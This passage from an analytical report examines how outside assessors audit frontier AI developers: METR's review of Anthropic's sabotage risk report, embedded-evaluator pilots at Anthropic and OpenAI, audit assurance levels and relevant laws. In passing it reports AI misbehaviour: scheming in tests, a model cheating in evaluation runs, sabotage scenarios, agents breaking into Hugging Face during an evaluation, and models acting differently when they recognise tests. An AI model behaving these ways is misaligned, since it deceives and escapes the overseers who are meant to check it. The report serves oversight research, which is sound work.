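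Much of the proposed additional evidence is process evidence, which earlier sections found to be weaker than evidence about the product. The gap is smaller for AI models, because the product evidence is also weak. Some process evidence also has the advantage of not depending on how the model behaves in tests. For example, if a developer can show that it removed nearly all the material on a dangerous subject from the training data, an assessor has reason to expect that the model knows little about that subject. If the model also does badly in tests on the subject, the two findings support each other.

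Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk is difficult when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues observe that if the severity is effectively infinite, so is the risk, however small the probability. They suggest reducing the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a risk owner stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But British regulators apply this principle only to risks below an upper limit of tolerability, and nobody has set such a limit for frontier AI.

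The risk owner would still need behavioural tests. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which reduced the measured rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Both rates measure how models behaved in tests, so before accepting a rate of under 1%, the risk owner would have to judge whether it would be the same in use.

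## What assessors of AI developers are allowed to see

An assessor judging whether a model behaves in use as it did in tests would want logs of its real use, details of its training and the results of every test, including any that the developer left out of its report. The developer holds all of this. The British defence standard provides for an independent auditor with reasonable access to a contractor's safety records, but an outside assessor of an AI developer usually sees only what the company agrees to show. For instance, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company had done a hazard analysis, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

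Good evidence can mislead if the developer chooses which parts of it the assessor sees. Suppose the maker of the factory press ran 2,000 tests, and the press closed by itself in three of them. The maker then gives the assessor the logs of 500 successful tests. Every log is accurate, and another team could repeat those 500 tests with the same results, but the logs would give the assessor the wrong idea of the press. If she had picked 500 of the 2,000 logs at random, she would have had about a 58% chance of finding at least one failure.

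### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence readers can place in an audit of an AI company. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can speak to | Recommendation in January 2026 |
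|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Baseline for all frontier AI; equals the best practice of the time |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible; needs research |
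| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose serious deception | The same range, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible; needs research |

An AAL describes the audit, not the company's safety. An AAL-2 audit could establish with some confidence that a company is careless.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power and the company's records of its safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true, since a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days.

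Only AAL-4 rules out significant deception, so an auditor at either of the recommended levels could still be deceived. BAE Systems' silence about the Nimrod's open hazards showed that this is a realistic worry even in an old industry.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. They also know better than most people what developers have refused to show assessors.

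### What METR could confirm about Claude Opus 4.6

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave it a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might hide a weakness in the company's code or corrupt the training data of a later model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

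For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read Anthropic's full report, including five passages the company had removed from the public version, and a draft of its internal review. They asked Anthropic's staff more than two dozen questions and also had results from METR's own tests.

The reviewers could confirm some things themselves. In one set of METR's tests, they found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although they had not checked the two models in the same way. They could also judge the five redactions, and agreed that publishing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though they thought Anthropic could have released part of one.

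On other points, METR depended on Anthropic's answers. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those tasks. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor, but does not report repeating the scan or the check.

Anthropic had measured how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In another answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who had read only the public report would have had no reason to make either adjustment.

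METR needed no special access to make one of its best criticisms. To show that the model could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. A separate public document showed that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

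METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims. It judged that Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly enough for all 14 claims it rated on this point, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight of the 15. The report contained little evidence that put an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, and no thorough analysis of whether the model recognised when it was being tested. More access would probably not have helped, because Anthropic apparently had not done the necessary experiments.

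METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The reviewers therefore relied partly on the model's service history, and their review came too late to inform the decision to release it. The review did improve the report, which Anthropic revised after reading METR's draft. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

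Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review but did not, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. A veto would have been hard to hide because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way.

### Working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors have to start work long before a model is ready for release. A developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In addition, a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Apollo's example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.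 The problem arose long before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning text they produce before answering.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer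 data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Assessors may see evidence that the public does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after the announcement. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that even this team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

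For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which was much broader than the right it had just announced. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

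Other documents from the same project show how much a public version can leave out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that number, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower one.

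In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to raise that disagreement.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

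Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-level access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The protocols cover the scope of each project, disputes, conflicts of interest and how long assessors may have to wait before publishing.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this, since Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site, from early December, to examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they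 request. The table compares this pilot with METR's two arrangements at Anthropic.

| | METR's sabotage review, early 2026 | METR's team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor sees | The full report, an internal review and answers to questions | Internal tools, offices and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
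| What the company can redact | Sensitive information | A few categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What else the company can block | The whole review | Nothing further; it has no veto | Any results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The last restriction is serious. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish what it finds, although Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise from such models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

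Apollo Research has more time and people. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls placed on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo, too, can explain publicly what limited its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. An assessor with a narrow assignment can answer useful questions, such as whether a particular test detects deception. But four narrow reports would not justify an opinion on whether the company's use of its models is safe unless somebody also examined the gaps between them.

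### What the laws require

These arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic can still turn an assessor away. It gives METR access under its own commitment, and it has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute.

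American state laws mostly require developers to produce documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Assessors can read what a company has promised in its framework, and the state can learn what went wrong from incident reports, but neither document lets an outsider examine the evidence behind a decision to release a model.

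Illinois has gone further with a law that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028, and their value will depend on what question the auditor answers and which records they can demand.

An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests that its framework requires before each release. To judge whether those are the right tests, the auditor would have to assess the framework itself and perhaps run different ones. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures.

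The European Union asks for outside testing more directly, though with exceptions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of models that pose systemic risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test them. They can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks they have already dealt with, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because few organisations currently do this work.

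### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An assessor who knows a company well may be too close to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR also lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

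METR's published work counts against the strongest version of this criticism. It has disputed Anthropic's reasoning in detail, publicly disagreed about the early warning threshold and reported how much evidence the company had removed. But in each case METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether to keep cooperating with an assessor that had called its models too dangerous to use.

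METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI. Refusing payment removes one obvious conflict of interest but leaves another, because an evaluator that studies frontier models needs developers to keep giving it access. The evaluator also still needs someone to pay its staff. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

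A fully independent assessor with no access would not be a good substitute. DeepMind's outside reviewers had to guess at the scope of its safety case, whereas METR could ask Anthropic's staff such questions and get answers. A legal right of access would reduce the conflict between independence and access, because the company could no longer punish a critical assessor by withdrawing its access.

The right to publish is equally contentious. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic also argues that some safety information would help malicious people. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to boards and sometimes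 regulators.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing audits that the science cannot yet support. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. She argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential and still give a useful opinion because readers know roughly what it means from accounting rules, but no such rules exist yet for an opinion that a model poses low risk.

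METR's November assessment supports Cotra's argument. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they could not see it.

A developer could reduce this problem without publishing its secrets by letting a second assessor examine the same restricted evidence before seeing the first one's conclusions. The assessors could then publish where they agreed and disagreed. OpenAI's pilots will not provide this comparison, because Apollo and Transluce have different assignments.
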